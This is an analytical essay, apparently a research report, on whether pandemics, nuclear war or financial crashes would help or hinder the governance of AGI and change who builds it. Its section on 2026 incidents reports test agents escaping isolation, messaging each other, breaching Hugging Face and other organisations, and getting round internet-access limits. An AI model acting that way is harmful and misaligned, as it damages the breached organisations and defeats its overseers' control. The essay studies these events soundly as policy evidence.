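Gorbachev had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in January 1986, three months before the Chernobyl accident. The accident probably strengthened his conviction, much as earthquakes sped up talks that Greece and Turkey had already begun. Reactor accidents and nuclear war are also closely related dangers, since both can spread radiation over cities. A leader would need more imagination to connect a pandemic with the dangers of AGI, and more still to connect a financial crash with them.

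### Do worries crowd each other out?

A disaster could also make people worry less about AI. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so becoming more anxious about one threat makes them less anxious about others. Some early evidence supported this. Concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States after the 2008 financial crisis, and people became more likely to doubt that the problem was real.

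Covid-19 allowed researchers to test the idea on a much larger shock, and attention to climate change fell sharply. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Before late March 2020, links about climate change made up 0.25 per cent of the total on a typical day. Over the following months this fell by 80 per cent, to 0.05 per cent. It recovered briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires, and then fell again.

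During the Covid-19 pandemic, people's worry about climate change held steadier than their attention to it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four measures of how serious they considered climate change did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. In June 2020, when Britain was still under fairly strict lockdown, 55 per cent considered climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world, while 33 per cent chose Covid-19. Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets mentioning climate fell by more than half. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that attention to climate change fell in the United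 States, Italy and China as concern about Covid-19 grew, but worry about climate change did not.

One possible explanation, which Evensen and colleagues suggest, is that climate change may now be a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which it was not in 2008. Concern about AGI has had much less time to become established, so it might fade more easily.

People living through a war may even worry more about other dangers. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. Just over half said the war had changed their lives completely. Of these, 56 per cent were highly worried about suffering from bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years, compared with 44 per cent of those the war had affected least. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex and region. But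 they surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether the war had caused the worry. Anxious people may report both more disruption from the war and more worry about the weather. The survey also asked about a personal and fairly immediate danger, and people who worry about that may not worry about the distant future.

Even if people stay worried about other dangers after a disaster, paying less attention to them could still matter. In research reported by CU Boulder (2020), psychologists found that briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening and more worth tackling. Legislatures are even more obviously limited, because they can vote on only so many things. DeLeo and colleagues note that between March and June 2020 the US Congress held three series of votes, all on Covid-19, and postponed its other business. An AI bill could have stalled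 that spring even if every member had remained worried about AI.

Critics of talk about existential risk from AI similarly argue that stories about extinction distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Each participant then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

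The headlines about extinction made participants more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. The main exception was in the second experiment, where participants who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Every group in that experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

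These results make it less likely that ordinary people can hold only one worry about AI at a time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they provide little evidence about what happens to research grants or regulators' time. Reading five headlines is also much milder than living through a catastrophe. Together, the studies suggest that survivors could keep believing AGI is dangerous while their governments stopped doing anything about it.

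### The AI incidents of 2026

Security failures in 2026 gave AI companies and governments warnings about AI itself. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

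The companies responded first. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

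The incidents very probably caused most of these pauses, since the companies acted within weeks and restricted the kinds of work that had gone wrong. But OpenAI had a second reason for caution in August. It had warned that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules, a possibility it could not rule out. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the breach.

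OpenAI's decision to shelve a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, has a weaker link to the breach. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A developer might have shelved such a model even without the breach, though the summer's events had shown what could happen after releasing one.

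Political responses are harder to attribute. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. Still, he had rejected AI guardrails only two weeks earlier, and the incidents plausibly contributed to the change. But Amodei also argued from the speed of AI progress, which would have alarmed people without any breach.

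The United States and China agreed in late September to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments had held official talks on AI as early as 2024, and the new agreement came out of a summit that also dealt with trade, so the channel may not be a direct response to the summer's events, though it looks like one.

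Some measures that took effect around this time were under way before the breach. By April 2026, New York had finalised its RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models from January 2027. California had passed a similar law in 2025. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies became public in September, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

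This sequence fits the research on focusing events fairly well. Several incidents close together probably had more effect than one would have had, and politicians turned to existing ideas, such as outside audits. The strongest actions were temporary pauses by companies, which could stop their own training without waiting for a legislature. Whether such pauses make AGI safer depends on how developers use the time.

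The security breaches of 2026 are weak evidence about what would follow a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. They involved the AI systems that people were worried about, so nobody had to draw lessons about AI from a different hazard. They also left governments, markets and laboratories intact, and the companies were rich enough to afford a pause. If warnings this direct led mainly to short pauses and voluntary promises, an unrelated disaster of similar size would presumably do even less for AI safety. A global catastrophe would be much larger and might change survivors' attitudes to risk in ways that no security breach could, but it might also leave their government with no time to think about AI.

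## Would institutions still be able to govern AI?

Leaders with no time to think about AI could leave it to specialists, but few people do this work today, and those who survived would still need money, authority and access to the AI companies. Research on wars and smaller shocks suggests that surviving governments might become better at giving orders but less trusted and less willing to accept limits on their own power.

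### What governing AGI would take

A government that wanted to control the development of AGI would first have to know what developers were building. It would need staff who understand AI well enough to test it, computers to run the tests on, and a legal right to see the systems. If a test went badly, a regulator would need the power to order the developer to stop, and the developer would have to obey. If the government itself was the developer, only a court or a legislature could stop it. Countries approaching AGI at the same time would also need ways to warn each other of accidents and to check that they were all keeping to any agreement.

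Several organisations already do parts of this work, but they are small and new:

| Organisation | Founded | Size | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | More than 100 technical staff | Test models that companies agree to share |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (originally the AI Safety Institute) | 2023 | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | Test models under voluntary agreements |
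| European AI Office | 2024 | About 125 staff in 2025 | Demand information from developers and help the European Commission enforce the AI Act |
| METR | 2023 | A few dozen staff | Test models that companies agree to share |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 2025 | 40 experts | Review evidence for governments |

For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, was founded in 1957 and has about 2,500 staff.

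Verification is the least developed part of AI governance. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure radiation, but AI inspectors would have to find the chips and work out what developers had used them for. Researchers have proposed chip registers, chips that report their location, and data centre inspections, but no treaty yet relies on any of these. The new channel for AI incidents between the United States and China is too untested for either side to know whether the other will use it honestly.

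Even well-established inspections can stop quickly. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. They suspended inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and after Russia invaded Ukraine they could not agree to resume them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without another inspection. Inspections would probably have resumed after the pandemic if not for the war.

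The three government bodies in the table work mainly in London, the Washington area and Brussels, so a nuclear war between Russia and NATO could kill most of their staff in a day. A pandemic or a crash would spare more of the staff, but ministers might cut the bodies' budgets or give them more urgent work. In March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration postponed most routine factory inspections, even though it had thousands of employees and decades of legal authority.

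### Trust after epidemics

Regulators can do more with a small staff when people follow rules voluntarily, and people are more likely to do so if they trust the government. In *The Political Scar of Epidemics*, Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2024) studied political trust using Gallup surveys of about 750,000 people in 142 countries from 2006 to 2018. For each person, they calculated the share of the population affected by epidemics when that person was 18 to 25, the age when political attitudes tend to form. They then compared people of different ages within the same country, adjusting for the effects of age itself.

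The people with the highest exposure had lived through eight years in which epidemics affected an average of about 3 per cent of the population. Compared with people with no exposure, they were 5.1 percentage points less likely to have confidence in their government, 6.2 points less likely to approve of its leader and 7.2 points less likely to believe that elections were honest. These gaps are sizeable, because only about half of all respondents gave a favourable answer to each question. The gaps were up to four times larger among people aged 26 to 35, and had almost disappeared about two decades after the epidemic.

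Most people had much less exposure than this, so a typical epidemic did less damage. But comparing age groups would miss any loss of trust that affected all ages equally. The loss was more than twice as large for people who had lived under a weak government (one that was divided, unpopular or short of support in the legislature). In a companion study, the same economists found that epidemics also reduced young people's trust in scientists. Losing that trust could be especially harmful for AI governance, because most voters and politicians cannot judge tests of advanced systems for themselves.

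A government that handles a disaster well may gain trust. Eichengreen and colleagues cite research finding that trust in government rose more in the regions most exposed to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, particularly where the authorities responded successfully. Personal losses also seem to affect trust. *Crises and Political Polarization* (2022) found that Americans whose household income fell by at least a fifth in any two months during Covid-19 came to trust Congress, hospitals and private companies less. After a nuclear war, a government that kept its people fed might therefore have more authority over AI developers than before.

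Trust between strangers may last longer than opinions of a government, because parents pass it on to their children. No surveys of trust exist from the time of the 1918 influenza, so Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, in *Epidemics and Trust*, estimated its effect on trust from the answers of later generations. Using American surveys from 1978 to 2018, they compared people whose families had emigrated from the same country before and after the pandemic. Across 18 countries of origin, each additional influenza death per 1,000 inhabitants was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share of descendants who said that most people can be trusted.

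The fall was larger, at 2.2 points, for countries that had stayed neutral in the First World War. Aassve and colleagues suggest that people there understood the epidemic better because their newspapers were free of wartime censorship. Their evidence is indirect, because they had to use each respondent's birth year to infer when the family emigrated, and their sample is small, at 18 countries. They also warn that the effects of one epidemic do not easily carry over to another.

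### Votes after financial crashes

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a systemic banking crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 per cent on average, the equivalent of rising from 10 to 13 per cent of the vote. The far left gained less. Street protests increased, and after the Second World War governments also tended to have smaller majorities following a crisis. Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect, and the effects were much weaker after equally severe slumps without a financial crash.

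Far-right parties often oppose international commitments, so their gains could make an AI treaty harder to ratify. Smaller majorities would make any new AI law harder to pass, whichever party was in power. Most of these effects fade within ten years, as the economist Jérémie Cohen-Setton notes in a review for the think tank Bruegel, but they could still hinder AI governance if AGI arrived before then.

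### Emergency powers

A government could use emergency powers to halt a dangerous training run within hours, but also to seize a company's models and keep judges, journalists and outside testers away from them. About nine in ten constitutions provide for emergencies, and by May 2020 around half of the world's governments had declared a state of emergency because of Covid-19.

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If the chance of decline in a normal year were 2 per cent, it would rise to 3.5 per cent, so most emergencies would pass without a decline. The estimate is fairly uncertain, and an earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 per cent. That version also described emergencies as a possible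 symptom of a democracy already in trouble, so some of the decline might have happened without the emergency.

Governments sometimes break the law when they declare emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 unlawful declarations out of 853 and found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during Covid-19, unlawful emergencies were instead substantially more common among democracies, and that countries with a stronger rule of law were at higher risk. A good legal record may therefore offer less protection in a global emergency than one would hope.

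Stronger powers also don't reliably make a government more competent. In *Emergencies* (2022), the same two economists found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this result, and other differences between the countries may explain it.

An emergency's effect on democracy seems to depend on its type. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) covers 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. Emergencies that governments declared over armed conflict or mass protest were associated with a decline in democracy. Those declared over terrorism had no clear effect, and those declared over natural disasters were associated with an improvement. Even without a formal emergency, countries scored about 0.01 to 0.03 higher, on a scale from 0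 to 1, on measures such as freedom of expression in years with a natural disaster. For instance, after an earthquake in 1985, Mexico's authoritarian ruling party had to recognise opposition groups, which then played a large part in the recovery. But the gains were short-lived.

Other researchers find that natural disasters harm democracy. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) estimates that storms reduced island countries' democracy scores by about 4 per cent in the following year. Researchers at IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict and cooperation, report that repeated disasters make democratic decline 1.5 times more likely, mainly because governments find emergency measures hard to give up. Because the studies disagree, they give no firm basis for predicting how a volcanic eruption would affect oversight of AI. The case for expecting harm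 is stronger for a war, because leaders can present any check on their power as help for the enemy.

Democratic checks were already weakening in some important countries before any global catastrophe. *Liberal democracy suffers its great leap backward*, an opinion article from the New Zealand Initiative, cites data from V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy worldwide. In that data, 44 countries are moving towards authoritarian rule, and Britain and the United States are among those newly in decline. These two countries host the best-known government institutes for testing AI.

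### Can war make states stronger?

War has also led governments to build many of the institutions they now rely on. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers created tax offices and bureaucracies largely to pay for armies, and that these outlasted the wars. The Second World War had a similar effect in the United States. About 4 million Americans paid income tax in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945. In 1943 the government began taking the tax directly from wages, and it still does.

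The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson turned the argument into a model in *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009). A government can spend money now to improve its ability to tax later. If it expects a foreign war, this investment is more attractive because every group will want the revenue spent on defence. If it expects to lose power to a hostile domestic group, it invests less, since its opponents could use the stronger tax system against it. In their data, countries that had fought more foreign wars up to 1975 later tended to collect more tax and have better legal protection for property.

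By this reasoning, a war between the United States and China could strengthen government control over AI more than years of peacetime debate would. Each government would want to know where its chips were, who was using them and which engineers it could trust. A wartime register of chips could later help inspectors verify compliance with a treaty.

But the history of successful states leaves out those that war destroyed. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. War also did not produce strong states in much of Latin America. The sociologist Miguel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that governments there fought limited wars and paid for them by borrowing, so they had less need to build tax systems. A nuclear war might last days, which would give governments no time to improve their administration before losing much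 of it.

War can also strengthen cooperation among ordinary people. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies that used surveys and behavioural experiments in more than 40 countries. People who had experienced wartime violence tended to cooperate more within their communities and participate more in local groups. This could help survivors restore the power and food supplies that any government depends on.

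However, some evidence suggests that people become more generous mainly towards their own group. Bauer and colleagues warn that this could harden divisions and help explain why many countries return to violence after a war. An AGI treaty would need cooperation between former enemies, so greater loyalty to one's own group could make a treaty less likely.

Violence does not always increase trust in a country's own leaders, either. *Terrorism & Democracy in Burkina-Faso* (2025) reports that trust in the president and the army fell in the two years after terrorist attacks, while support for military rule temporarily rose. People can evidently want a more forceful government while losing confidence in the one they have.

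### Control without restraint

After the Second World War, the United States passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a new civilian commission a monopoly over the material for bombs and strict control over research. The act also ended the sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. If a war had a similar effect on AI, private developers would face much tighter control, but foreign inspectors would find it harder to see what the government was doing.

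How well such a state governed AGI would depend largely on who was building it. If companies were still building it, a stronger government could license them, search their data centres and stop a reckless project. If the government had taken over the work, safety would depend on the courts, legislators and outside testers who could restrain it, and a war would probably weaken all of them. A disaster could therefore make safety rules easier to enforce, but also make it less likely that anyone would enforce them against the most powerful developer.

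Courts can sometimes restrain a government even during a war. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so, and he returned the mills at once. A company whose AI laboratory the government had seized could hope for a similar ruling. But the Korean War was far away, and American cities and courts were undamaged. A president who believed that a rival was about to launch missiles or complete AGI might not obey.

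### Stretching the evidence to a global catastrophe

All the statistical studies cover shocks much smaller than a global catastrophe, except perhaps those that include the world wars and the 1918 influenza. Scaling up their results can produce impossible figures. If each influenza death per 1,000 people reduces trust by 1.4 percentage points, a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would reduce it by 140 points. The relationship must change at some higher death rate, but the data do not show which. Surveys and election records also leave out countries that could no longer conduct surveys or hold elections.

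The studies are most useful for predicting the effects of a banking crisis or a pandemic about as deadly as that of 1918. Either seems likely to reduce trust somewhat, fragment politics further and make governments more tempted to rule by decree, with large differences between countries. For anything worse, a few historical cases are probably a better guide than the studies' averages.

The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly one in seven. Its government survived, built its own atomic bomb and refused international control of atomic energy. This fits the idea that a catastrophe can make a state better at mobilising but no more willing to accept limits, although Stalin's government had accepted few limits before the war. Poland's institutions had much less control over what followed, because the country came under Soviet domination. No one could have predicted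 this difference from the number of deaths alone, since Poland lost at least as large a share of its people.

A government that survived a nuclear war would still have to replace its specialists. Vannevar Bush expected a long shortage of scientists even in the undamaged United States of 1945. Far fewer people can test frontier AI, and any who survived could probably get better pay, or at least better food, by helping to build it instead.

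## Who would build AGI afterwards, and with what values?

The largest long-term effect of a catastrophe might be to change who controls AGI. Even perfect safety research would not protect people from overseers who wanted to use an aligned AGI to rule them forever. Beckstead, MacAskill and Shulman argue that a catastrophe could leave AGI with worse overseers. Their critics reply that the survivors might be about as democratic and decent as people are now, or that a permanent effect is extremely unlikely.

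### Why the builders might be worse

In his essay for GiveWell, Beckstead worries about "irrevocable technological mistakes" by people without enough wisdom or foresight. He thinks a superintelligence would be much more likely to be misaligned if less capable and less thoughtful scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world than if excellent scientists built it in an open society. He also wants people to make decisions about genetic enhancement and geoengineering under the best possible conditions. He considers today's conditions quite favourable by historical standards, so he sees more room for a catastrophe to increase the danger than to reduce it. He told a commenter that this made him uneasy about "rocking the boat".

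Beckstead also describes bad outcomes that involve no technical accident. If a disaster hit open societies hardest, authoritarian ones would become relatively more powerful, and a culture opposed to tolerance and equality could dominate the world. An authoritarian regime might also take hold while other countries were weak and later use advanced technology to make its power permanent. In either case, civilisation could regain its wealth, and even settle other star systems, yet turn out much worse than it might have.

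In his essay for Forethought on improving the future, MacAskill doubts that new democracies would fully replace any that a catastrophe destroyed, because he thinks the world is more democratic than one should expect from "a reroll of history". He also expects survivors to be less trusting, cooperative, impartial and open to new moral ideas.

The twentieth century lends some support to the claim that democracy depends on luck. In *The Third Wave* (1991), the political scientist Samuel Huntington counted 29 democracies after the First World War, 12 in 1942 and 36 in 1962. Much of the recovery depended on who won the Second World War. If some technology had permanently fixed every country's form of government in 1942, the long-term future would have been far less democratic than if this had happened in 1962. But Huntington's figures also show how quickly democracy can recover, even after a war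 that killed tens of millions.

Beckstead had also heard people argue that interrupting modern progress might be good, because it has harmed the environment, equality, animals and traditional cultures. He replied in the GiveWell essay that progress has been good overall, and that people could correct many of its faults with far less harm than hundreds of millions of deaths.

### A war that left China in the lead

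In an online exchange, Shulman replied to Vasco Grilo, who had argued that nuclear war is extremely unlikely to cause extinction. Shulman agreed that direct extinction was the wrong thing to focus on, but described a scenario in which a war between NATO and Russia largely destroys the NATO economies and their part of the chip supply chain shortly before AGI arrives. China would then dominate the world while AGI was being built. Shulman thinks this would greatly increase the chance of permanent totalitarianism, in which one dictator's values override everyone else's, even where other people's wishes would take few resources to satisfy. He considers this effect very large compared with the risk of direct extinction.

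The scenario does not require a nuclear winter, and a severe one would make it less likely, because crop failures would devastate China too. China has much less computing power for AI than the United States, but it would have the largest remaining stock if American data centres were gone. Its main difficulty would be replacing worn-out chips. The most advanced lithography machines come from the Netherlands, a member of NATO, so China would have to develop its own or make do with older technology. That could delay AGI by years, but China might have no serious rival during that time.

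A war could also remove a check on whichever country came out ahead. MacAskill points out in the Forethought essay that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the chip industry. He expects this to give them considerable bargaining power once AI starts to improve very quickly, and suggests strengthening their position so that no single country ends up with all the power. If the war destroyed their factories, they would lose that bargaining power.

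Grilo's main objection to the scenario was that the United States might attack China as well, to avoid leaving it as the world's leading power. There is a precedent in the American nuclear war plan of 1961, which called for bombing China along with the Soviet Union in a full-scale attack, even if China had stayed out of the fighting. A war that ruined both the United States and China would leave no obvious leader in AI.

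Grilo also said there had been little research on how much it would matter whether AGI came from China or the West, and Shulman agreed that journals had published little on it. One-party rule is a good reason for concern because it leaves fewer courts, voters and journalists to stop a leader from using AGI to keep power. However, MacAskill warns that even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens as workers or soldiers. A democracy that had just fought a nuclear war might also be governing by decree. The effect of Shulman's scenario therefore depends on how China would govern after the war, and on how democratic the United States would have been when it built AGI if there had been no war.

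### How AGI could make values permanent

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, argues that the main causes of past change may disappear with AGI. This is a reply to a common objection to worrying about bad governments, which is that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade. Rulers have often tried to make their values last, and nearly all have failed in the long run. They died and could not choose the values of the next generation, and rebellions, invasions, new inventions and natural disasters upset their plans. AGI could help rulers overcome all of these obstacles.

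Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman explained how in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). MacAskill summarises their method, which a dominant world power could use to enforce a constitution indefinitely:

1. The rulers train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. They give it the means to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution.
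3. They store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the AGIs in use learn and change, the rulers reload the original to check that the others still have the same goals.

The last step would let a government with stored copies, in effect, ask the framers of its constitution what they meant. Human institutions cannot do this, so American judges have to work out the framers' meaning for themselves. A country that did not dominate the world could use the same method within its borders, and two countries could use it to enforce a treaty if each could inspect the other's systems.

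Other technologies could make a regime still more durable. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies. A later regime might not even need to watch its citizens. If most of the population were AI systems, the rulers could design them to support the regime.

Finnveden and his colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Society can keep changing after lock-in. For example, if China became the dominant power after building AGI, its form of government might change many times, but the range of likely futures could still differ from the range under American dominance.

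A government could make its power permanent in stages. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, but use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This is a particular concern after a catastrophe, because an emergency government might intend to stay only until the harvests recovered, but obtain AGI before then. The government could also have defensible reasons for tightening control. MacAskill notes that widespread surveillance could help prevent the use of biological weapons, and people who had survived an engineered pandemic might well accept it.

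None of this guarantees a bad outcome. A dictator could reconsider or give up power, although MacAskill thinks dictators are less likely than other people to encounter arguments against their views. Lock-in could also preserve good values. MacAskill suggests that if the United States built superintelligence first and based its new institutions on its founders' liberal ideas, those founders might have shaped the very long-term future.

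### How likely is lock-in after a nuclear war?

Grilo noted that *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about whether lock-in is possible, rather than how likely it is. He said he would not be surprised if the chance of an AI lock-in due to nuclear war this century were below one in 100 million. Shulman replied, without giving a figure, that his own views went beyond what the paper covered and that he did not consider the chance of lock-in remote if the Chinese Communist Party led the development of AGI.

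Grilo's number is extraordinarily low. He put the annual chance of nuclear war at about 1 per cent, which implies a chance of slightly more than one in two by 2100. For the total to stay below 10⁻⁸, fewer than one nuclear war in 50 million could lead to lock-in. Fairly sceptical assumptions give much higher results. Suppose, for illustration:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
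| A nuclear war occurs before AGI | 50% |
| AGI arrives within a few decades of the war | 30% |
| The war changes who builds it | 30% |
| The new builder tries to lock in its rule, where the old one would not have | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 10% |

Multiplying these gives 0.045 per cent, which is 45,000 times Grilo's figure of 10⁻⁸. The inputs are invented, but getting a figure as low as Grilo's requires assuming that at least one step is nearly impossible, and Grilo did not say which.

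A commenter made a more general objection to Grilo's similarly tiny estimate of the extinction risk from nuclear war. The commenter argued that if there is a 10 per cent chance that a risk is above 0.001 per cent, a reasonable person should put it at no less than 0.0001 per cent, even if it is probably close to zero. Grilo accepted this reasoning but thought his estimate would stay extremely low. He pointed out that someone who knew nothing about lotteries might guess that a ticket had a one in a thousand chance of winning, when the real chance was one in 100 million. But lottery organisers publish the odds, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how governments would behave with AGI. It is therefore hard to justify such a small number as a best estimate, and Grilo did not present it as one.

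Rejecting Grilo's figure does not show that Shulman is right, because a risk can be many thousands of times greater than 10⁻⁸ and still be small. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the long-term future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. But his estimate covers everything that might happen, and he does not say how much of it depends on wars or other catastrophes.

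Grilo also guessed that most of the risk of permanent global totalitarianism involves no major catastrophe. As weak evidence, he cited Metaculus forecasters, who at the time thought an AI dystopia was about five times as likely by 2050 as the destruction of humanity by AI. The forecast did not separate dystopias that follow a catastrophe from other dystopias. If he is right, the risk of lock-in could be serious, but nuclear war would account for only a small part of it.

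### Where the survivors would be

The fullest reply to Beckstead and MacAskill is OscarD's Effective Altruism Forum post, *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (2026). It considers a war much worse than the one in Shulman's scenario. A country behind in the race to superintelligence attacks out of fear, the war escalates, and a severe nuclear winter leaves fewer than a billion people alive. OscarD thinks a civilisation that recovered from this would quite likely be democratic, though probably less so than today's, but mainly wants to show how uncertain the question is.

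A nuclear war might leave a larger share of the surviving population living in democracies, although Beckstead and MacAskill fear that a catastrophe would destroy democracies in particular. The United States and Europe would be major targets, but OscarD expects Russia, China, the Middle East and much of Africa to suffer about as badly, and Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa to suffer least. These southern countries are unusually democratic and far from the likely targets, and most of the smoke would stay in the Northern Hemisphere. The surrounding ocean would keep their coasts warmer and provide fish, and those that normally export food would have more to spare.

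The evidence for this list is fairly thin. OscarD based it partly on answers from AI language models, but also quotes a study that names Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the island nations most resilient to a sudden loss of sunlight. These countries have long democratic traditions, except for the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, which are poor and very small. South America and South Africa have less reassuring political histories. Argentina was a military dictatorship until 1983 and Chile until 1990, and South Africa held its first election open to all races in 1994. Even the older democracies might not stay open if millions of starving people tried to reach them.

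OscarD and Shulman come to different conclusions partly because they have different wars in mind. The location of the surviving AI industry depends on who fights and on how much smoke reaches the upper atmosphere. The following table gives rough guesses:

| Catastrophe | Who might lead in AI afterwards |
|---|---|
| War between NATO and Russia, with little smoke | China |
| War between the United States and China, with little smoke | A country that stayed out, such as India, if it could get chips |
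| Large nuclear war with a severe nuclear winter | Australia, New Zealand or southern South America, after a long period of rebuilding |
| Severe pandemic | Probably today's leaders, unless the disease hit one of them much harder than the others |

Australia, New Zealand, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay have only about 100 million people between them and make no advanced chips. If any less damaged country still had working data centres and chip factories, it would probably build AGI long before they could.

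### Would democracies come out ahead?

OscarD agrees with MacAskill that the world is unusually democratic, and so expects some decline in democracy after a catastrophe. But if many isolated communities survived, the number of democracies among them would matter less than how the first community to industrialise and spread across the world was governed. OscarD thinks this community would probably be a democracy, because good evidence links democratic and inclusive institutions to long-run growth. The main source is *Why Nations Fail* (2012), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Inclusive institutions give many people a share in government and let them profit from new ideas, while extractive ones let a small group exploit everyone else.

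Tomasik drew on the same book in his 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, but according to a summary of it that he quotes, extractive institutions can also produce growth when an economy is far behind the most advanced technology. Survivors with books and abandoned machines would be in this position for a long time, since they would be rebuilding known technology rather than inventing it. The Soviet Union, for example, industrialised rapidly in the 1930s under one of the most brutal governments in history. A dictatorship might therefore conquer its neighbours before a democracy's advantage in innovation had much effect.

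The measured advantage of democracy is also modest. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years. Starting with twice as much farmland, or with an intact power station, could easily give a community a larger advantage. Tomasik thought technology was more inevitable than democracy because conflict forces societies to develop technology, and he gave China as an example of a technologically advanced country that is not democratic.

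To see how often democracy arises, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score each for how democratic it was and how closely it was connected to an earlier democracy. About four seemed to be independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala (a state in what is now Mexico). OscarD checked the doubtful cases by hand, but calls the exercise messy and the result weak evidence. Democracy might have appeared with industry even without these earlier examples.

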